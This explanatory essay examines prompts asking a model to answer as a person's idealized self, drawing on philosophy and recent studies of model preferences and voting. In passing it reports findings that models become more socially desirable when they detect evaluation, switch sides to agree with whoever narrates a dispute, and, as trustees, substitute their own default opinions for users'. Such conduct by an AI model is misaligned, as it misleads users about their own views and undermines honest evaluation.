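1. It is unfair for the city to charge drivers for coming into the centre to work.
2. It is fair for the city to charge bus passengers for coming into the centre to work.
3. No difference between the two charges affects whether they are fair.

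Ana's three beliefs can't all be true. If the charges don't differ in any way that affects fairness, they must both be fair or both be unfair. She can restore consistency by giving up any one of the three.

| Ana gives up | What she then believes | Her view of the charge on drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment 1 | Both charges are fair | It is fair |
| Judgment 2 | Both are unfair, so buses should be free for people going to work | It is unfair |
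| Judgment 3 | The charges differ, perhaps because a fare pays for a ride and drivers already pay fuel tax | It is unfair |

Each repair makes Ana's opinions consistent, so an instruction to answer as a version of Ana "whose opinions fit together" doesn't determine the answer. The model has to choose a repair. If it favours road charges by default, it may give up Ana's first judgment and present the result as if logic required it.

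A safer prompt leaves the choice to her:

> Here are three things I believe. Explain why they can't all be true. For each one, describe the most plausible set of views I could hold if I gave it up and kept the other two, and tell me what else I would have to accept. Don't choose between them.

### Reflective equilibrium

The standard philosophical account of how to make such choices is *reflective equilibrium*, a term John Rawls introduced in 1971. As *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) summarizes it, a person goes back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising either to remove conflicts, until nothing needs to change.

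*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a fuller version with three parts. The person starts with moral intuitions and filters out unreliable ones, which leaves *considered judgments*. They then look for principles that explain those judgments. Finally, they bring in background theories, such as an account of how economies work or what people are like, which should have independent support. Any part can be revised to fit the others, and the process never ends.

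Ana might begin with her confident judgment that bus fares are fair, look for a principle behind it, and settle on "people should pay for what their journey costs others". Then she reads that her van's fuel tax covers only part of what its journeys cost the city in delays and dirty air. That would count against giving up the third judgment, because fuel tax was her reason for treating drivers differently. She might accept the charge, or she might find that she is surer the charge is unfair than she is of the principle, and replace the principle with one about what people can afford.

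This is a more useful instruction than "be consistent", because it requires a model to work at every level and to treat Ana's firm judgments as evidence. But it doesn't specify how firm a judgment must be to defeat a principle, or how much a principle's simplicity should count in its favor. Philosophers have formalized the process, but a model following it on Ana's behalf still has to estimate how strongly she holds each belief, or ask her. Reflective equilibrium can also be path dependent, since a principle she adopts early may change which later judgments seem reliable.

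### Can an inconsistent model make a person consistent?

Models' own preferences aren't very consistent. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by gradually improving outcomes. If a model prefers a decent generator to some unrelated benefit, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that benefit.

They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. For each ladder and alternative, this gave seven win rates, *p*₁ to *p*₇, showing how often the model chose each version over the alternative. The preferences passed the test if the rates never fell:

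> *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ *p*₃ ≤ *p*₄ ≤ *p*₅ ≤ *p*₆ ≤ *p*₇

On average, only 59.5% of the sequences passed. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Their choices became inconsistent with that order when they compared each version with something else.

The test is strict, because one changed choice out of 20 can make a sequence fail. Most sequences did rise overall. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that chose the generator every time, however bad the generator was, would have seven equal rates and would pass. The table therefore also gives the share of sequences with a statistically detectable trend, for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with reasoning both off and on.

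| | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

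Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less incoherent, and five of the six models passed more often with it. But the share with a detectable trend fell in all six. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models choosing the same side at every step, which is consistent but less sensitive to how good the outcome is.

With reasoning on, an average of 89% of sequences passed for outcomes about life and species, but only 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. These averages come from four, one and three ladders respectively, so they are only weak evidence that models are least coherent where people disagree most.

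People aren't perfectly consistent either, as Abdel Haq and colleagues found when they repeated a choice between life stories. A model doesn't need coherent preferences to point out that three sentences conflict. Deciding how to resolve the conflict is harder, because it means weighing fairness to drivers against very different things, such as free buses and clean air. The models ordered options inconsistently in comparisons that resemble this one.

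Training a model to be more consistent might not solve this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral arguments that the model scored itself. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. The trained model also gave more direct advice, but it accepted the user's framing slightly more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%). In another test, when the other party told the story instead, the trained model switched sides to agree with the new narrator in 44% of cases, hardly better than the original model's 45.3%.

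Ana's prompt tells the story from her point of view. She can ask the same question again with the three judgments restated in the words of a bus passenger who supports the charge, and see whether the model still recommends the same repair.

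## Being the person one wishes to be

Ana's mother and two brothers live a few streets away. She visits them most evenings and lends her brothers money she can't spare. Last year she turned down a place to train as a mechanic in another city because she couldn't bear to leave them. She wishes she were less attached to her family. More facts or more time to think might not change this, and her opinions don't contradict each other. She has a strong desire to be near her family and would rather it were weaker.

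The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this structure in 1971. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as visit one's mother. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as Ana's wish to want those visits less. Frankfurt distinguished having a desire from acting on it, using the example of a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving but doesn't want it to make him take the drug. If he also wanted it to make him take the drug, he would have a *second-order volition*. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that Frankfurt's "wanton" has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desires move him. The phrase "the person you wish you were" therefore has very little content for a wanton.

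Ana's wish is ambiguous in the same way. If she lost the feeling, she would move to the other city without much pain. If she kept the feeling but stopped letting it determine her choice, she would still move but would want to know how often the trains run home at weekends.

### Aspired, admired and likely selves

A "better" Ana could be the self she aspires to be, the self other people would admire, or the self she is likely to become. These selves differ in Ana's case but not in Fred's, because he wishes to be rid of his hatred, most people would admire a less hateful Fred, and Yudkowsky supposes that he would grow into one.

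| | What determines it | Her attachment to her family |
|---|---|---|
| Aspired self | What she wants to want | Weaker |
| Admired self | What other people approve of | As strong as now, perhaps with firmer limits on lending |
| Likely self | Her habits, circumstances and age | Probably stronger |

The last row draws on psychological research, reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), suggesting that people care more about close relationships as they get older. But circumstances can also have the opposite effect. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alex, who cares deeply about her family but takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. Over a year, family becomes less important to her than success. Predicting how Alex or Ana will change can't replace asking what she aspires to, because Alex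 may be becoming someone she never wanted to be, and Ana may never change in the way she hopes to.

Admiration depends on who is judging. Ana's neighbours may admire a devoted daughter, while her colleagues may admire someone who leaves and learns a trade.

The aspired self isn't necessarily the wisest of the three. Ana may have picked up her wish from a friend who teases her for being soft, or she may have it only when she is tired. Lang notes that people's pictures of who they want to be are often incomplete, romanticized or contradictory, and usually change. Ana can ask whether she wants to have her wish, but the answer will be another wish that she could also question.

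### What the model needs to know

For this condition to have content, Ana has to describe the change she wants and its limits. She could write:

> I want to stop turning down opportunities because of my mother and brothers. I don't want to care less when one of them is ill. I would accept missing birthdays, but not losing touch. I have wanted this for about three years. Predict whether the person I want to be would take the training place, and tell me which of these sentences your answer depends on.

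The limits matter because people also care about how they change. In Lang's example, someone who wants to lose 20 pounds may not want to do it in a month by any means necessary.

The person's description should include concrete choices, because general statements of what people value can be poor guides to what they choose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data on 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11. Some of the gap between stated values and choices may arise because people describe the values they wish they had. Someone may sincerely wish to value accuracy and still give a high rating to an answer because it is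 long and neatly formatted.

Examples that illustrate the relevant trait can help a great deal. In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models which of four options an invented user would prefer. Without information about the user, the models were right 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Adding the user's preferences on other subjects raised this to only 29% when they reflected a mixture of personality traits, but to 63% when they all reflected the relevant trait. The models could even follow traits that few people admire, such as low conscientiousness, for which accuracy rose from 17.5% to 95%. So Ana might add two or three of her past decisions that the person she wants to be would have made differently, such as lending money to her brother in March.

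*Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research showing that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, so a person may not know beforehand what she wants. *Beyond expert users* (2026) presents a test in which an AI agent has to help simulated shoppers develop preferences as well as state them. The test is easier than real life because it assumes that one action by the agent is enough to form a preference and that the shopper never changes it afterwards. Leading models still failed to help the shoppers develop their preferences.

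### What the model fills in

If Ana writes only "answer as the person I wish I were", the model has to make up the traits she wishes she had. No one seems to have published a test of that exact phrase, but there is evidence about a similar instruction, to make a good impression.

Psychologists call it *socially desirable responding* when people choose answers that sound good over answers that are true of them. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured this in nine models playing 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model filled in a personality questionnaire twice per persona, once answering honestly as that person and once trying to make the best possible impression. For each trait, they calculated:

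> *d* = average change in score across personas ÷ standard deviation of those changes

The sign for neuroticism is reversed, so a positive *d* means a change towards what people approve of, such as being more agreeable or less anxious. If agreeableness scores rose by 1.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, *d* would be 2. For a given average change, *d* is largest when every persona changes by about the same amount, whatever their original personality.

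When the models rated one statement at a time, *d* was consistently large. Okada and colleagues then paired the same statements so that the two in each pair were about equally desirable, and asked the models which one fitted the persona better. This made *d* much smaller, and the scores still largely matched the assigned personalities.

Okada and colleagues told the models to make a good impression, so their experiment shows what models can do on request rather than what they do without being asked. But Salecha and colleagues (2024) found a similar shift without such a request. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), they found that models' answers to personality questionnaires become more socially desirable once the models can infer that they are being evaluated.

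A vague idealizing prompt may therefore lead a model to describe the self others would admire instead of the one the user wants to become. For Ana, that would probably be a warm, patient daughter with healthy boundaries, nearly the opposite of the person she has in mind. She can check by asking the same question about "the version of me that would make the best impression" and comparing the answers. She can also use the paired format and ask whether her wished-for self puts loyalty or independence first, since both sound good. She will learn more from that than from asking whether that self is loyal, because a model will probably just say yes.

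### What people want and what they want to want

Real people can report both their actual and their ideal preferences. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, 2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used these answers to train models that predicted both preferences for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

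They then recommended one of the ten articles to each of 6,488 new participants. Depending on the group, it was the article the person would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Participants could choose the recommended article or a random one, but everyone then read the recommended one. The table compares the actual and ideal groups, using only the 2,504 people for whom the two recommendations differed. All ratings are on a seven-point scale.

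| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were less keen on the articles they ideally wanted, but felt better off after reading them. That suggests an ideal preference is more than something people say to look good, though the evidence isn't conclusive. Participants rated a single article right after reading it, and someone who has just read personal finance tips instead of a paternity scandal may think they ought to feel better off. Khambatta and colleagues also chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed greatly, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary reading.

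Before the main experiment, the researchers checked how much personalizing the recommendations helped. If everyone had received the article with the highest average rating for actual preference, people would have rated it 52.5 out of 100. Personalized choices raised that to 59.1. For ideal preferences, the single most popular article scored 65.1 and personalized choices scored 68.3, a gain about half as large. People's ideals may be more alike than their actual tastes, or their reactions to other articles may reveal less about their ideals than about their tastes.

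If people's ideals are fairly similar, a model could please many users by giving everyone the same respectable answer, and their approval wouldn't show that the answer reflected anything about them individually. That answer would fail people like Ana, whose ideal is unusual.

### Talking to a future self

Some chatbots speak as the user at a later age. In *Future You* (2024), researchers built and tested a web-based chat with an AI-generated future self. Participants became less anxious, had fewer negative emotions and felt more continuity with their future selves.

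These benefits come from having the conversation and don't depend on the prediction being right. A reassuring older self might calm Ana even if nothing it described ever happened. An older self also mixes the person someone is likely to become with the person they want to become. If the chatbot says "I'm glad I took the course", Ana can't tell whether it is predicting her satisfaction, expressing her hopes or encouraging her.

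### The anchoring problem

A user's aspirations can change while a personalized AI advisor is helping with them, a difficulty Lang calls the *anchoring problem*. The advisor can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user began with, but this may hold people to ideals they have outgrown. It can instead "chase the horizon" and follow whatever the user now says they value or aspire to, which may help them make excuses.

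Lang imagines an advisor that keeps two models of the user, one of who they are and one of who they aspire to be, and gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap. A lapsed vegetarian might ask whether to eat the meat a generous host has cooked. The advisor mentions the user's vegetarian ideal, and the user replies that this isn't who they want to be. Lang gives three possible explanations: the advisor misunderstood the user from the start, the user's values have really changed, or the user still holds the ideal and is denying it because it is hard to live up to.

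If the user is sincere and knows themselves well, "I never wanted that" suggests that the advisor made a mistake, and "I no longer want that" suggests that the user's values changed. But someone who is making excuses may say either. To narrow this down, Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between two kinds of conflict. Some conflicts are only practical, like having one day in a town that offers both a good hike and a good concert. In others, a person has two ways of seeing what matters, and each shuts out the other. People act against their better judgement only in conflicts of the second kind, and more deliberation doesn't resolve them.

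Lang would have the advisor support the outlook the user has thought about and endorsed, but only by default. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape slavery while believing this is wrong, and his sympathy is better than the principle he fails to follow. Ana's attachment to her family might likewise be wiser than her wish to be rid of it.

Lang's proposed answer is *co-reasoning*, in which the advisor and the user must give each other reasons. The advisor asks what the user was thinking and feeling, and whether they have met similar demands before. It asks for a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. If the matter is still unclear, it leaves its models of the user unchanged and waits.

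This seems better than either extreme, but Ana's case shows how hard it is to carry out. Suppose in January she says she wants to be less attached, and in June she says family comes first. Lang suggests that a feeling of having betrayed one's integrity is evidence, though not proof, that someone is acting against their better judgement. But Ana would probably feel guilty whichever way she decided, because guilt about leaving is part of being attached. Asking people for more justification when they change their minds also favours whatever they said first. Ana didn't have to justify her wish in January, and it may have been the passing mood.

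The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang replies that co-reasoning leaves the decision with the user. That reply doesn't apply to a single idealizing prompt, because the model then gives a verdict without exchanging reasons with the user. Ana can get closer to co-reasoning by asking the model to question her about her wish before it predicts anything, and by answering its questions again a month later without rereading her first answers.

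### Learning who one is from the record

Giubilini and colleagues propose iSAGE, a language model trained on material the user chooses from their past, such as reflections on ethical questions, social media posts, questionnaires and conversations about dilemmas. It could also draw on calendars, emails and spending. The system is hypothetical, and they don't test it.

The system is meant to support self-knowledge and self-creation. People learn about themselves partly by observing what they do, but they often remember their actions as better than they were, so a record can reveal things that introspection misses. The system would tell a user that someone who had made their choices probably puts one value above another and would therefore decide a certain way, and it would include its reasons and a level of confidence. The user could reject the description and might learn something from working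 out why.

People also become who they are partly through their choices, so the system would show how their priorities had changed and might still change. In Alex's case, it would detect that she was visiting her parents less often and suggest video calls before her trips. It would also point out that her career now seems to matter more to her, so that she could decide whether she wanted this.

The same method could mislead if applied to Ana's data. Her calendar and bank account would suggest that she puts family above almost everything. That accurately describes the desires she acts on, but the data contain little trace of her wish to have different ones. If she cut back her visits to her family as she intends to, a system that treated family as her settled value might report a growing gap between her values and her conduct and suggest that she call them. The system has to consider what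 she says she aspires to as well as the record of what she does.

Giubilini and colleagues discuss other problems. An environmentalist who learns how far she falls short may give up on the cause. Users may lose confidence in their ability to describe themselves, or learn distressing things about themselves. They may attend only to what the system can measure, or treat becoming a better person as a game. The system could also put the whole burden of improvement on individuals when their circumstances need to change. Ana's circumstances, for example, might change if her brothers had steadier work.

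A system's predictions could also be self-fulfilling. If it tells Ana that people like her never leave home, she may stop applying for courses. Lang worries similarly about users who believe the machine knows them better than they know themselves, and recommends that advisors influence people as little as possible unless the user asks otherwise.

### Endorsing it afterwards

Another way to judge a change is to ask whether the person approves of it later. Kanwal and Tran call this *reflective endorsement*, and they define it for an AI system that affects someone over a period of time:

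> *D*(*τ*, *θ*) ≤ *ε*

Here *τ* is the whole course of events, including how the person's beliefs and preferences changed, and *θ* is their preferences at the end. *D* is how dissatisfied they are with the course of events, judged by those final preferences, and it is high if they would prefer some readily available alternative. The system may act only in ways that keep *D* within a tolerance, *ε*. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure *D*, which parts of the past count as open to revision, and how to combine a person's short-term wants with their deeper values.

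This definition gives authority to the person someone is likely to be at the end of the period, even if that person is no wiser or better informed than before and is not who they ever wished to become. Suppose dissatisfaction, *D*, runs from 0 to 10 and the tolerance is 2. If Ana takes the course, makes friends and grows used to seeing her family once a month, her dissatisfaction after ten years might be 1. If she stays, and the evenings at her mother's become the centre of her life, it might also be 1. Both scores are within the tolerance, so she can't use the test to choose between the two lives.

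Successful brainwashing would also pass this test, but Kanwal and Tran limit a system's influence on a person as well. They compare the person's preferences with those she would have developed under some baseline, and restrict both the total difference and how fast it grows. Someone has to choose the baseline, which for Ana might be ten years without an AI advisor, or ten years with a sensible friend to talk to.

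At least one developer uses a similar idea in its instructions for a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. The January 2026 text describes acceptable reliance on Claude as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

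The clause is about how much people depend on Claude, and doesn't permit Claude to replace what they ask for with what a wiser version of them would want. Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They don't say how long the imagined reflection lasts or how much the person knows by the end.

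Claude is supposed to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life, so that it doesn't impose its own idea of a good life. Askell and colleagues' examples include encouraging genuine connection and supporting a person's growth. Most users can have both, but Ana would have to see less of her family to take the course.

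## Long-term interest and the model's own position

Ana may not know who she wants to be, but she still has interests. She could ask a model to vote on the road charge in whatever way serves her best over the next 30 years, even if she wouldn't vote that way herself. Political theorists would call the model a *trustee* in this role, whereas a *delegate* votes as their constituents would. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgment as well as his hard work.

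In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare the delegate and trustee roles and relate the trustee to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Their delegate prompt is a current-self prompt. With their trustee prompt, they ask the model what would be good for the person, which is close to asking what Railton's ideal advisor would recommend, except that the model is the advisor.

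### Invented voters and real policies

GPT-4o invented 100 American voters for the experiment and wrote a biography of each from a list of demographic facts. Thirty-nine are Democrats, 36 are Republicans and 25 are independents, and 36 of the 100 have incomes below $50,000. Carlos Ramirez, for example, is a 29-year-old manager at a technology firm who lives with his younger brother in San Diego, volunteers at his church and cares about immigration reform.

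The voters consider 15 policies. Ten are contested, meaning experts have no stable agreement about them. These concern the minimum wage, abortion, race and gender in hiring, universal healthcare, sex education, eating meat, immigration, housing for homeless people, prison sentences and pensions. On the other five, according to Fulay and colleagues, experts favour allowing genetically modified food, requiring vaccination for public schools, keeping tariffs low, keeping fluoride in the water and restricting carbon emissions.

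Each policy also has a reversed wording. For example, the reverse of "We should increase the amount of immigration into the United States" is a statement in favour of limiting or reducing it. A model that favours one side should answer yes to one statement and no to the other.

Fulay and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. To find a model's default position, they asked it, without describing a voter, whether it would support the policy and whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. For the delegate, they gave the model a person's biography and asked how that person would vote, using five wordings.

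With the trustee prompts, the model gets the same biography but scores how well the person would fare if the policy passed and if it failed, from 0 to 100, instead of giving a vote. A formula then turns the scores into a vote.

### Putting a weight on the future

The simpler formula uses one score for the short term, *S*, and one for the long term, *L*:

> *U*(yes) = *α* × *S*(yes) + (1 − *α*) × *L*(yes)

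*U*(no) is defined the same way, and the trustee votes yes if *U*(yes) is higher than *U*(no). The weight on the short term, *α*, can be anything from 0 to 1.

One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican who manages staff at an arts organization and looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude votes against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scores a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. If *α*, the weight on the short-term score, is 0.6, yes comes to 61 and no to 65, so the trustee also votes no. Changing only *α*, to 0.4, brings yes to 64 and no to 60, so the trustee votes yes.

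The other formula divides the next 30 years into six five-year periods, with a score *u* for each:

> *U*(yes) = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + *α*³*u*₃ + *α*⁴*u*₄ + *α*⁵*u*₅

Suppose a model scores Ana's life with the road charge at 30 for the first five years, while she adjusts, and 60 for each later period. Without the charge, every period scores 50. If *α* is 1, all periods count equally, and the total is 330 with the charge and 300 without it. If *α* is 0.5, the totals are about 88 and 98. The vote changes from for to against when *α* falls below roughly 0.71, which is equivalent to discounting the future by about 7% a year.

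A high *α* favours the long term in this formula but the short term in the other. Fulay and colleagues average the results of both methods, so they presumably reversed one of the scales first. The formulas also define a long-term view differently. At its most long-term setting, the first gives the short term no weight, while the second gives the next five years the same weight as any other five.

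### Where the votes moved

The table gives the share of votes on contested policies that matched the model's own default, then the percentage-point change in agreement with experts on the consensus policies. The consensus figures for the two GPT models are averages across individual statements.

| | Contested, delegate | Contested, long-term trustee | Change on consensus policies |
|---|---|---|---|
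| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% | +17 |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% | +4 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% | +4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% | −7 |

All four models moved towards their defaults on contested policies, and three of them moved towards the experts on the others.

Republican profiles moved by far the most. On contested policies, 19% of their delegate votes matched the default, compared with nearly 62% of their long-term trustee votes. Agreement with the default rose from 78% to 81% for Independents and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% among profiles with incomes below $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those above $100,000. On the consensus policies, agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87% for Republicans and from 79% to 88% for the low-income group.

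The published results for individual policies are easy to misread because they measure agreement with the model's default answer, not support for the policy. Claude Sonnet's figure for raising tariffs rose from 63% to 99%, but its default answer is no, so its support for raising them fell from 37% to 1%. On increasing immigration, all four defaults are yes, so the two measures are the same, and average support rose from 59% to 92%.

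### Yes to both sides

GPT-4o mini moved in the wrong direction on the consensus policies because it supported opposing policies, which is a separate problem. As a trustee, it had 97% of profiles voting to ban GM food and 100% voting to allow it, and 97% voting to raise tariffs and 100% voting to keep them low. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model isn't capable enough to give reliable scores.

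GPT-4o also leans towards yes, though less strongly, while Claude Sonnet doesn't. As a trustee, GPT-4o voted yes on raising tariffs for 44% of profiles and yes on keeping them low for 100%. This lean exaggerates the shift towards the model's default answer when that answer is yes, as it usually is for the original wordings. On those wordings alone, GPT-4o's agreement with its default on contested policies would have risen from 64% to 90%, instead of from 63% to 83%.

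However, the shift remains when the wordings are combined. GPT-4o's support for increasing immigration rose from 66% to 98%, and its support for limiting immigration fell from 30% to 7%. A tendency to answer yes would, alone, have raised both figures. Ana can run the same check by asking how she would fare if the city introduced the charge, and then how she would fare if it promised never to.

### Better information or the model's opinion?

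On the consensus policies, a model's default almost always matched the expert view, so votes that moved towards one also moved towards the other. The question about long-term welfare may have led the models to use information about fluoride and tooth decay, or it may have led them to give less weight to the biography and return their default answer, which happened to match the experts'.

The second explanation also accounts for the movement on contested policies, where there was no expert view to move towards. This counts in its favour but doesn't rule out the first. Economists may disagree about whether a country should have universal healthcare and still agree that a poor family with sick parents would gain from it. If so, some of the movement on contested policies could come from better information about the voter's own situation, and it would make sense for low-income profiles to move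 more than rich ones.

GPT-4o's answers make that charitable reading hard to accept in full. As a trustee, it answered that virtually all 100 people profiled would be better off with universal healthcare, mandatory sex education, less meat eating, a universal pension and housing for the homeless. Eight of these people are under 25, and six earn more than $200,000 a year. The taxes would probably leave at least a few of the rich worse off, even if everyone gained something from living in a healthier country. Its answers seem to reflect the policies' merits for society as a whole, which the default question was about, more than their effects on each person.

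The defaults and the experts overlap, with one small exception. Claude Sonnet's default was no on the statement that GM food should be allowed "because they are safe to consume", although it also opposed a ban. The agreement figure for this statement rose from 87% to 96%. This is probably agreement with the experts, which would mean that the trustee votes followed them rather than the default. If it were agreement with the default, as its label implies, nearly every profile would have voted against allowing the food and every profile would have voted against banning it. But this is only one statement, and Claude may have objected only to the word "because".

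To separate the explanations properly, an experiment would need questions on which the model's default is wrong. Such questions exist, at least about facts. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals, such as whether a measure raised or lowered employment. For 878 of the findings, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, and the published result matched one side's expectation.

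The models averaged 70.3% accuracy when the evidence favoured intervention and 59.8% when it favoured the market, and 17 of the 20 were more accurate when it favoured intervention. Matching the questions for difficulty reduced the gap by only a point. The gap was largest for healthcare (20.2 points) and welfare (14.7), which are close to several of Fulay and colleagues' contested policies, and almost absent for trade (1.0). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the evidence favoured the market.

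It may be impossible, even in principle, to separate a model's knowledge from its opinions. When a trustee moves Maria towards universal healthcare because it predicts that her family would save money, that prediction may itself be biased towards government intervention.

The expert side of the comparison also has a weakness. Experts can agree that fluoride prevents tooth decay, but that doesn't settle whether a city should put it in everyone's water. A voter who accepts the science and votes no on grounds of consent has made no factual mistake, but the experiment counts the vote as disagreement with experts.

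### What counts as Maria's interest

Votes sometimes change for reasons other than the weight the formulas give to the future. Margaret, another invented Republican, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicts that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scores a yes vote at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and a no vote at 50 and 40, so yes wins at every possible weight. Her vote changed because GPT-4o was asked what would benefit her instead of how she would vote.

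The new question leaves little room for Maria's belief in self-reliance. Some of the trustee prompts list considerations such as money, relationships, happiness and career, but none includes the person's convictions. The model's answer for Maria includes the point that voting no would fit her belief in limited government, but its discussion of the long term covers only ageing parents, medical costs and working hours. Maria will probably still believe in limited government in 20 years, and she may think a vote should express her view of how the country ought to be run, regardless of how it affects her family.

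*Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of who has the standing to define a person's flourishing when an AI system is supposed to promote it. The prompts discussed here define flourishing loosely, and the model supplies the rest of the definition.

Long-term interest is therefore only one reading of an ideal self, and a rather thin one, because it leaves out what Maria aspires to and what she would think with more information or time to reflect. She might learn exactly how much universal healthcare would save her and still oppose it. A prompt about her interests can't produce that answer, but one about what she would think if she knew more could.

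### How the invented voters affect the result

Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check a delegate's prediction, because there is no real Maria to cast the vote. For the same reason, no one can ask her whether she would accept a trustee's decision once she understood it.

This matters for the most striking result, the shift among Republicans. On seven of the ten contested policies in their original wording, GPT-4o's delegate support was between 63% and 69%. Since 64 of the 100 profiles are not Republicans, the party label seems to have nearly decided the vote. Real partisans are less uniform. For example, about a third of the Republican participants did not support admitting fewer refugees before the America in One Room weekend. If the delegate answers exaggerated how closely Republicans follow their party, some of the shift under the trustee prompts came from dropping that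 exaggeration, and real Republicans would shift less.

The trustee prompts also change several things at once. They ask about welfare instead of votes, ask for numbers instead of a yes or no, and make the model consider both outcomes before any decision. A delegate that had to score how strongly Maria would favour each outcome would be a closer comparison.

### Defaults in newer models

The four models are old, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison with models released in 2026. Later studies suggest, though, that a single yes-or-no answer is a poor measure of a model's default position.

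Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians had also answered, and all of them came out left of the parliament's centre. Barmettler then gave leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked for a vote on each. Most models' votes agreed best with centrist parties. How far left a model was on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, progressive and conservative alike, which looks more like a bias toward the status quo than a political leaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote 98% of the time when given the short German summaries.

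Some of the centrism may reflect memorized referendum results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, including nearly all the close ones, and many of those results were probably in its training text. Still, a trustee experiment could reach different conclusions depending on whether it took its defaults from the questionnaire or the referendums.

The model's default position also changes with the conversation. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that ten models changed their stance on political topics according to the terms in the question, its premises and the user's stated ideology. A model may also take no position, which *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) counts as a refusal and a forced yes or no can't record. Before Ana concludes that a trustee has simply given her the model's opinion, she should check whether the model has a steady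 opinion on road charges.

### Advice for real voters

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, which kept real people's stated aims fixed. It used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. Each had given a position on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate change, and had rated how much each issue mattered. Gemini 3 Flash recommended a party using only these answers.

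To judge the advice, Atkinson and Saproza measured how far each voter was from each party on the three issues, using experts' ratings of the parties. They multiplied each distance by the issue's importance to the voter and added the results. For example, a voter at 9 on immigration and a party at 6 are three points apart. If the voter gives the issue the top importance of 5, that distance counts as 15.

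By this measure, in just over 50% of cases Gemini recommended a party closer to the voter than the one they had chosen, and in about 12% it recommended one further away. In most of the rest, it recommended the same party. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. This resembles the case of Fred and the boxes, since the model supplies knowledge of which party fits the voter's own aim.

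Some of the gain is to be expected, because people also choose parties for their leaders, their record and dozens of other issues. Advice that considers only three issues should match voters' views on those three better than their own choices do. On a stricter test, Gemini recommended the closest party, by the experts' ratings, to just under 70% of voters.

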